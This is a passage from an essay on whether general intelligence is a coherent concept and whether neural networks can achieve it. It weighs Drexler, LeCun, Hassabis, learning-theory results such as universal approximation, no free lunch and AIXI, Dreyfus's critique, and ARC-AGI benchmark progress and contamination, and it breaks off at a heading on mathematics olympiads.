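Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that an economy of AI systems could be generally intelligent even if no single system was. Drexler (2019) called this comprehensive AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence*. A service is anything an AI system does for someone, such as translating text or designing an aircraft part, and a complicated service can combine simpler ones. One way to organise services is to represent them and the tasks as lists of numbers, then send each new request to the service that matches it best.

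The set of services grows because it includes the service of developing new ones. Drexler reasoned that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and so will gradually automate its own development. He also distinguished learning from competence. A perfect learning algorithm could in principle learn anything, but it would need time and data to learn any particular job before it could do it. Once a translation system has learned to translate, it doesn't need the machinery for learning other jobs.

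This model leaves some room for general methods. Drexler wrote in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that "automated service development is general intelligence". A development process that can produce a good service in any field is a general method, even if every service it produces is specialised. But if each field needs a different process, people will still have to invent one for every new field.

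Drexler reviewed his predictions four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but acknowledged that a single technology, the language model, now provided many of them. This weakened his argument that one system with broad abilities would be too complex to build, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He noted that developers still adapt language models to particular tasks through further training and prompts, and concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". For example, a hospital's medical assistant and a bank's coding tool can be built from the same general model.

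### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he called the brain an approximate Turing machine, meaning a computer that could in theory carry out any computation with enough time and memory. He considered both brains and large AI models extremely general by this standard.

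LeCun answered in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that we don't notice this limit because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

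A simple count supports them on the size of the fraction. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 300 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2³⁰⁰ combinations of facts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it could give either answer for each. Most such rules have no pattern, so storing one would require writing out every answer. But no other physical machine could learn these rules either, and there would be no reason to want one that could.

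LeCun's standard is too strict for anything to meet, but Hassabis's is so loose that almost any computer can meet it. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory, for example, could learn anything computable by trying every possible program until one fitted the data. Hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent, because it would take longer than the age of the universe to learn anything interesting. People usually want to know how many useful things a system can learn in a reasonable time.

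Goldfeder and colleagues want research to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence but object to the word "general", so the dispute is partly about vocabulary.

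They also make the more substantial claim that specialists will outperform generalists, because a system has limited capacity and training on unrelated tasks can pull the same weights in opposite directions. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Yet they accept the bitter lesson, and expect designers to need less knowledge of proteins as computation grows, although the system would still benefit from concentrating on proteins. They recommend that a system first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data so that it can then specialise quickly. Their specialists could therefore come from a general method without hand-built expert knowledge, which is compatible with the claim that neural networks alone are enough.

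### What chess shows

Both sides use chess as an example. LeCun said that "we suck" at it because human memory is too small to search through many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good only by human standards, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer very hard. Hassabis finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, or play it as well as Carlsen's does.

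People look much better if we judge them by how many games they need to learn from. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, roughly 1/400 as many as AlphaZero played in training, though human players also learn from books and teachers. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, so if using tools counts, people can now play chess at a superhuman level, just as they can travel faster than a horse.

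The invention of chess is weaker evidence than Hassabis suggests. People keep the games that they find challenging but playable, so chess was likely to suit human minds. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is a fairer test, because proteins were not designed to interest people, and people are very bad at predicting their shapes without instruments or computers.

### What infants can do early

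Babies are useful evidence because they have had little time to learn. Psychologists often rely on babies' tendency to look longer at events that surprise them. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a doll go behind a screen and then saw a hand add a second one. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed babies a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, as though they had noticed what the person wanted. They showed no such preference when a mechanical claw did the reaching.

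In an earlier experiment by Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards they looked longer at two separate pieces of rod than at a whole one, which suggests that they had assumed the visible ends were connected. But when other researchers tested newborns, they looked longer at the whole rod. Babies may learn to make this assumption in their first months, or their brains may need that long to mature.

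A neural network can also acquire some knowledge of objects without having it built in. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that a V-JEPA video model trained on one week of unique video could tell physically possible events from impossible ones better than chance. That is less visual experience than a four-month-old has had, although the network saw the same clips many times.

### One learning rule, many structures

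The success of deep learning doesn't show that specialised structure is unnecessary. Rothschild (2026) explains why in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning. He argues that most modern AI relies on one mechanism, gradient descent towards a known target, and that engineers' great achievement was to find targets in very different fields. Text already contains its own targets, but other fields took more ingenuity. In image generation, engineers add random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict the noise. In games, the final result is too distant to show which moves were good, so the network learns to match its own later estimates of who is winning.

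The success of one learning mechanism across many fields undermines an old argument that people must be born with most of their concepts because no simple learning process could produce them. But the same learning rule can operate inside very different structures. Designers built convolution into image-recognition networks, for example, because it suits pictures. Rothschild concludes that the mechanism's success doesn't count against the evidence that babies have built-in biases about number, space and other people. Nor does it show that such biases exist. Whether people are born with most of their concepts, or with these biases, remains open.

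He cites a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that would reconcile the two. They suggest that evolution specialised what people perceive, attend to and want, but left the central learning process mostly general. A newborn's preference for faces would then work by giving the baby a lot of practice with faces. For AI, the equivalent would be domain-specific help in choosing the training data.

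### Things no ancestor did

The main objection to this view is that people do many things evolution can't have prepared them for. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares make this objection in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Our genes can't contain instructions for moon rockets, so these abilities must come from learning.

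Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can't learn everything, and they treat generality as a matter of degree. In their example, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and avoid traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares think human minds do more of what Beth does than other animals' minds do. Their argument shows that minds differ in generality but doesn't explain why, and they admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes a mind general.

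Hanson attributes human achievements mostly to culture. In his reading of the research on human uniqueness, people gained language and the ability to accumulate culture through several modest changes to the brain, without a clearly different architecture. No individual could build a moon rocket; it took thousands of specialists, using mathematics and metalworking that earlier generations had developed over centuries. A person who grew up alone in a forest would probably not even invent a good spear. Rockets may therefore be better evidence of how much knowledge a society can store and share than of the power of any one brain.

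Accumulated culture is a good explanation of why humans invent so much more than other apes. It is a weaker argument against a general ability, because culture only accumulates if each generation can learn it. The same child could grow up to be a metalworker, a mathematician or a lawyer, depending on who taught her. Evolution could not have built a separate ability for each of these trades, so she must be using an ability that works for all of them.

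## What mathematical proofs can and cannot settle

Supporters of neural networks cite proofs that a network can represent almost any function, while critics cite proofs that no learner beats any other on average, or that learning to behave like a person would take too long. Most of these proofs are correct, but they depend on assumptions that people tend to drop when they draw conclusions about general intelligence.

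### What a network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take a continuous function g (one without sudden jumps) on a bounded range of inputs, and choose a margin of error ε, however small. The theorem guarantees that some network f, with a single layer of units between input and output, satisfies

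|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x in the range. The layer has to be wide enough, and the fixed function inside each unit can't be a polynomial.

For example, let g be x² between 0 and 1, and use units that turn every negative total into zero. Each unit can put one bend in a line, so ten units can draw ten straight pieces that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The largest error is 0.0025, and doubling the number of units cuts it to a quarter. This approach becomes impossible with many inputs, because dividing the range of each input into ten gives 100 cells for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small grey picture. Functions with more structure need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions.

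The theorem also doesn't address learning from data. Someone who already knows g can choose weights to match it, but a learner sees only some of g's values, and many networks that agree with g on those values differ from it elsewhere. Marcus's copying network could have represented the rule "copy the number", but it learned a different rule that fitted the same examples. Universal approximation isn't unique to neural networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, but nobody expects fitting longer polynomials to lead to general intelligence.

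Universal approximation makes learning look easier than it is, because even when suitable weights exist, finding them can be hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights would make this network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check proposed weights, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The theorem makes learning look harder than it is, because it describes the worst case and doesn't show that training is usually hard. In practice, networks much larger than the task requires are often easy to train.

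Some people use universal approximation to argue that a large enough network could do whatever a brain does. They reason that brains are physical systems and that computers can simulate any physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects this argument and maintains that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system it would need to. Neither claim is a theorem. The idea that computers can simulate every physical process, known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is a conjecture about physics. Universal approximation would apply only once someone had described the brain's behaviour as a fixed function on a bounded range. But a network can sometimes learn to predict a system that nobody can model well with equations. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins without calculating the forces that fold them.

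### No free lunch

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem seems to support the view that each domain needs its own solution. Wolpert proved that if every possible function from inputs to outputs is equally likely to be the true one, any two learners have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data.

An example with three inputs shows why. Suppose that red, black and white berries are each either safe or poisonous, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. A learner finds out whether the red and black berries are safe and has to guess about the white ones. One learner always guesses that white berries are like red ones, and another always guesses the opposite.

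| Red (seen) | Black (seen) | White (not seen) | "Same as red" | "Opposite of red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
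| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right in four cases out of eight. No cleverer rule would do better, because exactly two rows fit whatever the learner has seen. The white berries are safe in one row and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right in only one of them. The same pairing works for any number of inputs.

This result supports domain-specific solutions less than it seems to, because they also do no better than other methods when averaged over every possible function. An expert's hand-built rules for recognising poisonous berries, for example, would do no better than a coin toss. The result depends on treating all functions as equally likely, and almost all of them have no pattern. If each function's outputs are written as a string of bits, fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the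 string, because there are so few short programs.

Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues replied in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems mostly produce data of low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In one experiment, a convolutional image-recognition network compressed the labels of datasets unrelated to vision, which it could only do by finding patterns in them. In another, GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that came from simpler formulas. Even language models with random weights tended to produce simple strings, so the bias doesn't come entirely from training.

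Their evidence removes the theorem as an objection to general methods, but it doesn't show that one network will suit every domain. Compressing a dataset only requires finding some of its patterns. A network built for pictures might do that with medical records yet do much worse than a method designed for them. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that data can be learned. A good cipher is a short program, so even a very long stream of its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but its security depends on nobody being able to learn the pattern from examples. Networks need problems whose patterns are simple in a way that training can detect, and we can only find out which real problems have such patterns by trying them.

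### An ideal learner that no computer can run

A preference for simple explanations also leads to a precise definition of general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

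Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.8/8 = 0.1. An agent that earned 0.4 in the simpler environment and the full 1 in the other would score 0.05 + 0.031, or about 0.08. The second agent earns more in total but scores lower, because the definition weights simple environments more heavily.

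Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across these programs. AIXI has no built-in knowledge of chess, language or space, and would learn about each by discarding programs whose predictions failed. So in theory, there is a domain-independent method for learning anything a computer can simulate.

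No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that went through all strings in order, used the first program to calculate K for each, and printed the first string with a K above one million. This second program would be much shorter than a million bits. (If it weren't, we could choose a larger number than a million.) But it prints the string, so the string's K can't be above a million, which is a contradiction.

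Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. A computer could run it in principle, but each action would take about t × 2ˡ steps, and 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ when l is 100. Even the ideal version has an inductive bias, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language could make AIXI follow a poor routine forever, because the language gives too much weight to environments where any departure from the routine ends all reward.

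AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence is impossible even in principle. Minsky and Hanson could reasonably answer that they were discussing minds with limited time and memory, and the theory guarantees nothing about such minds. AIXI also offers little direct support for neural networks, since it works by searching through programs.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

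Theorems about transformers are more useful here because they identify a specific weakness and a remedy. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, assuming a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates arranged in a fixed number of layers. Each gate either reverses a single yes-or-no input or checks whether all, any or most of its inputs are yes. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is, but the layers can get wider, growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists, because many gates can work on different parts at the same time. They are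 poorly suited to problems where each step depends on the result of the one before.

For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the problem is to find where it ends up after a list of swaps, such as "swap the second cup with the fifth". A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, so a list twice as long would take twice as many steps. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is. Most computer scientists think that no TC⁰ circuit can solve this problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

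The limit applies to networks that must handle sequences of every length, so it may matter little in practice. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, which might fit in a transformer with dozens of layers.

Writing intermediate steps removes much of the limit. After each swap, the model can write down where the ball is and read it back before the next, so the number of steps grows with the text. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in the class P if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve when its number of steps is limited in the same way. The same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested small transformers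 on step-by-step problems, including combining rearrangements of five objects. Shallow networks did badly when they answered directly and much better when they wrote out the steps.

Supporters of hybrid systems are therefore right that a network needs somewhere to carry out long procedures, but it can do so in text that it writes. As with universal approximation, the theorems show only that suitable weights exist. In Li's experiments, the training examples included the correct intermediate steps, so people had supplied the procedure.

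### A proof that learning to be human-like takes too long

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so they object only to the time learning would take.

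They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, whose examples each consist of a situation s and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples come from a distribution D, contain no errors and cost nothing to collect. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to look for a program A of limited size. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

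Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, and Ingenia needs a rate only slightly higher than that. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

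The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the examples are strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara to show that no efficient method can do this for every source of examples. Like most results of this kind, theirs assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

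Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could treat each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and run her method on the examples. It would return a program, which we could test on new examples. We could repeat this several times and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, we would know that a perfect program existed, and if it didn't, we could be fairly sure that none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

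Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They also rule out building human-like AI piece by piece, since an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole. Because their argument allows any method of building AI, their conclusion would count against hybrid systems as much as against neural networks.

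Guerzhoy (2024) showed in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because D changes its meaning partway through. At first, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but later Ingenia's method has to work on examples from any source that a fast program could generate. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on many of these other sources, and then it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

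Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although a network did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He compares the mistake to declaring a particular puzzle hard because the general class of puzzles is NP-complete. Checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true is NP-complete in general, but easy if each condition involves only two statements.

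Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem is at least as hard as the one they analyze, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very low target. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make her task easier, but that requiring her to succeed on every distribution makes it harder.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions that nobody can learn. For example, a patient person could scramble a message using a cryptographic function. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and if their written steps are in the data, the function may become easy to learn. Leaving the steps out makes the task artificially hard, and we don't expect an intelligent system to decode messages without the secret key.

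A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit it, as convolution suits pictures. Guerzhoy thinks these are fundamental obstacles, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Even a valid proof would apply only to imitating people, and a system could solve problems across many domains without behaving much like a person.

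There seems to have been little debate about the proof since, and no one appears to have published a repaired version. Van Rooij and Guest still described AI systems as decoys in their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*).

### Limits that people share

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) derives a similar limit for language models but concedes that it applies equally to people if human reasoning is also a finite formal system. In that case, the limit can't keep machines below the human level.

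The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people are not subject to the limit, because they can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. However, people can be sure the statement is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Nobody has shown that people could know that a formal system capturing all of their own reasoning is consistent.

### Arguments without a theorem

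Other critics base their arguments on the properties of neural networks. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, calls them "poor candidates" for AGI. One example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and couldn't adapt to unfamiliar maps. Such examples are evidence of the limits of particular systems, which better systems could overcome.

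In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that current kinds of neural networks cannot become generally intelligent at any scale because they are static function approximators that lack the structure needed for real understanding. He supports this with philosophical arguments and several theorems, but his conclusion doesn't follow from any of them.

Bui objects that the universal approximation theorem covers only well-behaved functions and doesn't explain how to find the right weights. Both are fair objections to treating the theorem as a guarantee, but they don't prove that neural networks alone can't reach general intelligence. He also cites a real limit on graph neural networks, which process objects and the connections between them. The standard kind can't tell one ring of six identical points from two separate rings of three, because every point has two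 neighbours in both cases. This limit applies to one architecture, and giving the points different labels removes it.

His main philosophical support is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but Searle says the man understands nothing. The argument assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would. General intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, so even if Searle is right, his argument can't show that a machine will lack it.

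A proof would also need a definition of intelligence precise enough to reason from. Bui defines AGI as a system that has every quality on some chosen list to some degree above zero, and he admits that "in a sense, we already have AGI" by this definition. He also acknowledges that his paper's definitions are subjective and that its points about architecture may not apply to future designs.

Bui's most useful point, which Sutton also makes, is that today's models stop learning when training ends. But this is a choice about how to train and run networks, and Bui makes an exception for networks that keep learning while in use. Catastrophic forgetting makes continued learning difficult, but no theorem shows that the difficulty is permanent.

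## Whether success in special cases counts as progress

No theorem settles the question, so people mostly judge neural networks by their results. When an AI system wins a medal or solves puzzles that earlier systems could not, some observers count it as a step towards general intelligence. Sceptics have objected since the 1960s that such successes may never lead to general intelligence, however many there are.

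### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the objection its best-known form. Two early AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress in their field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

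Dreyfus reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found the same history in each. Researchers succeeded early with simple cases, predicted much more and then got stuck. Dreyfus (1972) reported in *What Computers Can't Do* that five US government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first computer dictionary. A government report then found no prospect of useful results. Pattern recognition programs could read hand-sent Morse code or a limited set of printed letters, but Dreyfus called each "an ad hoc solution of a specific problem, without general applicability".

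He thought the slowdown could have two explanations. AI research might be like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last. Or it might be like climbing the tree, where no amount of extra effort helps and an entirely different technique is needed.

Dreyfus noted that a chess program called MacHack once considered 26,000 alternatives for a single move, while a human player considers 100 or 200. He thought people first notice which part of the board matters, and that programs without this ability would soon stop improving. In chess, however, more search turned out to be enough, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion by searching far more positions than MacHack. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory doesn't refute Dreyfus's point about general intelligence.

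One weakness of the comparison with tree climbing is that the height someone has reached is a poor guide to whether they are on the right track. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose 41 feet, lower than many trees, yet later engineers reached the moon by developing the same method. Dreyfus was also criticising programs that followed explicit rules. In 1965 he expected significant advances in the hardest areas to need a new kind of computer, for which the human brain was the only existing model. We therefore can't tell from his argument whether neural networks are a dead end, like climbing a tree to reach the moon, or an early form of a method that could work, like Goddard's rocket.

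### The whack-a-mole argument

A newer version of the objection came up in Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's debate with Abram Demski. Mateusz, who attended a live discussion between them, adapted it from an argument about AI safety. In that argument, a pessimist points out a danger, an optimist suggests a way to prevent it, and the pessimist points out another. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

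Mateusz saw the same pattern in the debate about capabilities. Benson-Tilsen would name something language models couldn't do, and Demski would suggest a fix. If each failure needs its own patch, and another failure appears after each patch, we should expect more failures that nobody has named. Mateusz concluded that nobody should expect superintelligence soon without a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with all the gaps in advance. Demski took the objection seriously but wasn't sure Benson-Tilsen held it, since Benson-Tilsen may have one large gap in mind.

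Demski replied that developers can retry after every failure, whereas a safety researcher who misses one problem in a superintelligent system may not get another chance. He added that people don't have to fix everything themselves. If AI systems become good enough at AI research, they can take over the patching even if they still have basic weaknesses elsewhere.

The benefit of unlimited retries depends on how much each patch fixes. Suppose a system can't do 10,000 kinds of task. If each patch fixes only one, 300 patches will leave 97% of them unsolved. If each patch fixes 1% of whatever remains, 300 patches will leave about 5%.

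Benson-Tilsen answered that developers could go on patching and get systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative. He agreed that AI could speed up the relevant research, but thought it probably wouldn't more than double the pace. In his view, most researchers never have one of the necessary ideas and a lucky few have one, so giving researchers more free time wouldn't produce proportionally more of them. He also thinks the leading companies are mostly working on other things. Whether Demski's second reply holds therefore depends on how much of AI research a patched system could do and how much requires rare ideas.

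### A test for progress

The rocket and the calculation about patches both suggest that success in a special case is progress towards generality if it transfers to other domains. The method could transfer, working elsewhere with little new design, or something the system learned could transfer, so that training in one domain makes it better at another. AlphaZero's method transferred, since one algorithm learned three board games, but a network that had learned chess was no better at Go.

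Someone who defines general intelligence by the number of tasks a system can do would reject this test and count each new task as progress, even if nothing transferred. Demski's second reply also gives a reason to care about programming in particular. A system that was excellent at programming and poor at everything else would fail the test but might still help researchers build a more general system.

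Benson-Tilsen would object that the test is too easy. If a language model improves at physics after training in mathematics, it may be making better use of physics it had already read. He would want to see it originate ideas in a field where it couldn't have copied them. There is also no agreed way to measure how far apart two domains are, and a claim of transfer means little unless we know that distance. Algebra is obviously closer to geometry than to running a restaurant, but most comparisons are harder to judge.

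### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 so that nobody could prepare for any particular one. Each puzzle has a different, unstated rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and usually shows about three pairs of grids as examples. For instance, the rule might be to fill every closed green outline with yellow and leave outlines with gaps unfilled. The solver then has two attempts to produce the right output for a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours.

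The puzzles require no language or specialised facts, only things young children know, such as that objects persist and can be counted. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules and take a person about five minutes on average, up from 30 seconds in the original.

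| Year | Method | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Search through hand-made operations | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | Test-time training with artificial puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| July 2026 | Reasoning model | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% (reported) |

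These scores are not fully comparable because competition entries had to keep costs low. The 24% entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 without the harness and $31 with it.

The 2020 winner used a library of operations that people had written for these grids, such as rotating the grid or cutting out its largest shape. The program tried chains of operations until one turned every example input into the right output. With 100 operations there are 100 million possible chains of four, so the program relied on computing power and a well-chosen library. The search would work in other domains, but somebody would have to write a new library for each, and the program learned nothing that it could reuse there.

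Test-time training does better on this count. For each puzzle, the program briefly trains an existing neural network on that puzzle's examples before it answers. Because three examples are too few, developers make more by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, which usually leaves the rule intact. The same approach could work on other problems that come with examples. But the team that won in 2025 also relied heavily on artificial puzzles it had generated for training, which would not help with a task like translating a letter.

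A smaller system, CompressARC, solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set with no prior training and no library of operations, about the same score as the 2020 winner. Its 76,000 weights start out random for every puzzle, and it trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of the examples. The weights can't transfer, since each set exists for only one puzzle, and the designers built in some symmetries that suit coloured grids. But the principle of looking for the shortest description could apply almost anywhere.

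The reasoning models are the strongest evidence of progress, because companies built them for general use rather than for these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes their gains to the ability to reason before answering, and reports that language models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The harness in the table, which makes the model propose, check and revise its solutions, is weaker evidence by the transfer test. It brought similar gains with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, but Chollet and colleagues considered the harnesses they had seen specific to one domain.

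### How much practice the models had

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the improvement comes from training on very similar puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After several million puzzles, even a private test the developer had never seen might contain little that was new to the model. The model would have practised on something close to each question without having memorised the test.

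The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. A model guessing two different colours from the ten would get both right one time in 90.

This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that Google had trained it on millions of imitations. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and the foundation publishes them so people can train on them. Chollet and colleagues suspect heavy exposure, but say they can't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised scores. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, were very low. This suggests the skill didn't transfer well, although the games also require exploration, which the puzzles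 don't.

Chollet and colleagues connect this with the foundation's two conditions for automating a domain, good coverage in the training data and checkable answers. They say human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. I think they overstate the contrast. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to choose the correct pair, A and 7. When Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule in 1982 to one about beer and the legal drinking age, nearly three quarters got it right, although the logic was the same. People also reason better about things they know, so they differ from language models only in degree.

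### Mathematics olympiads

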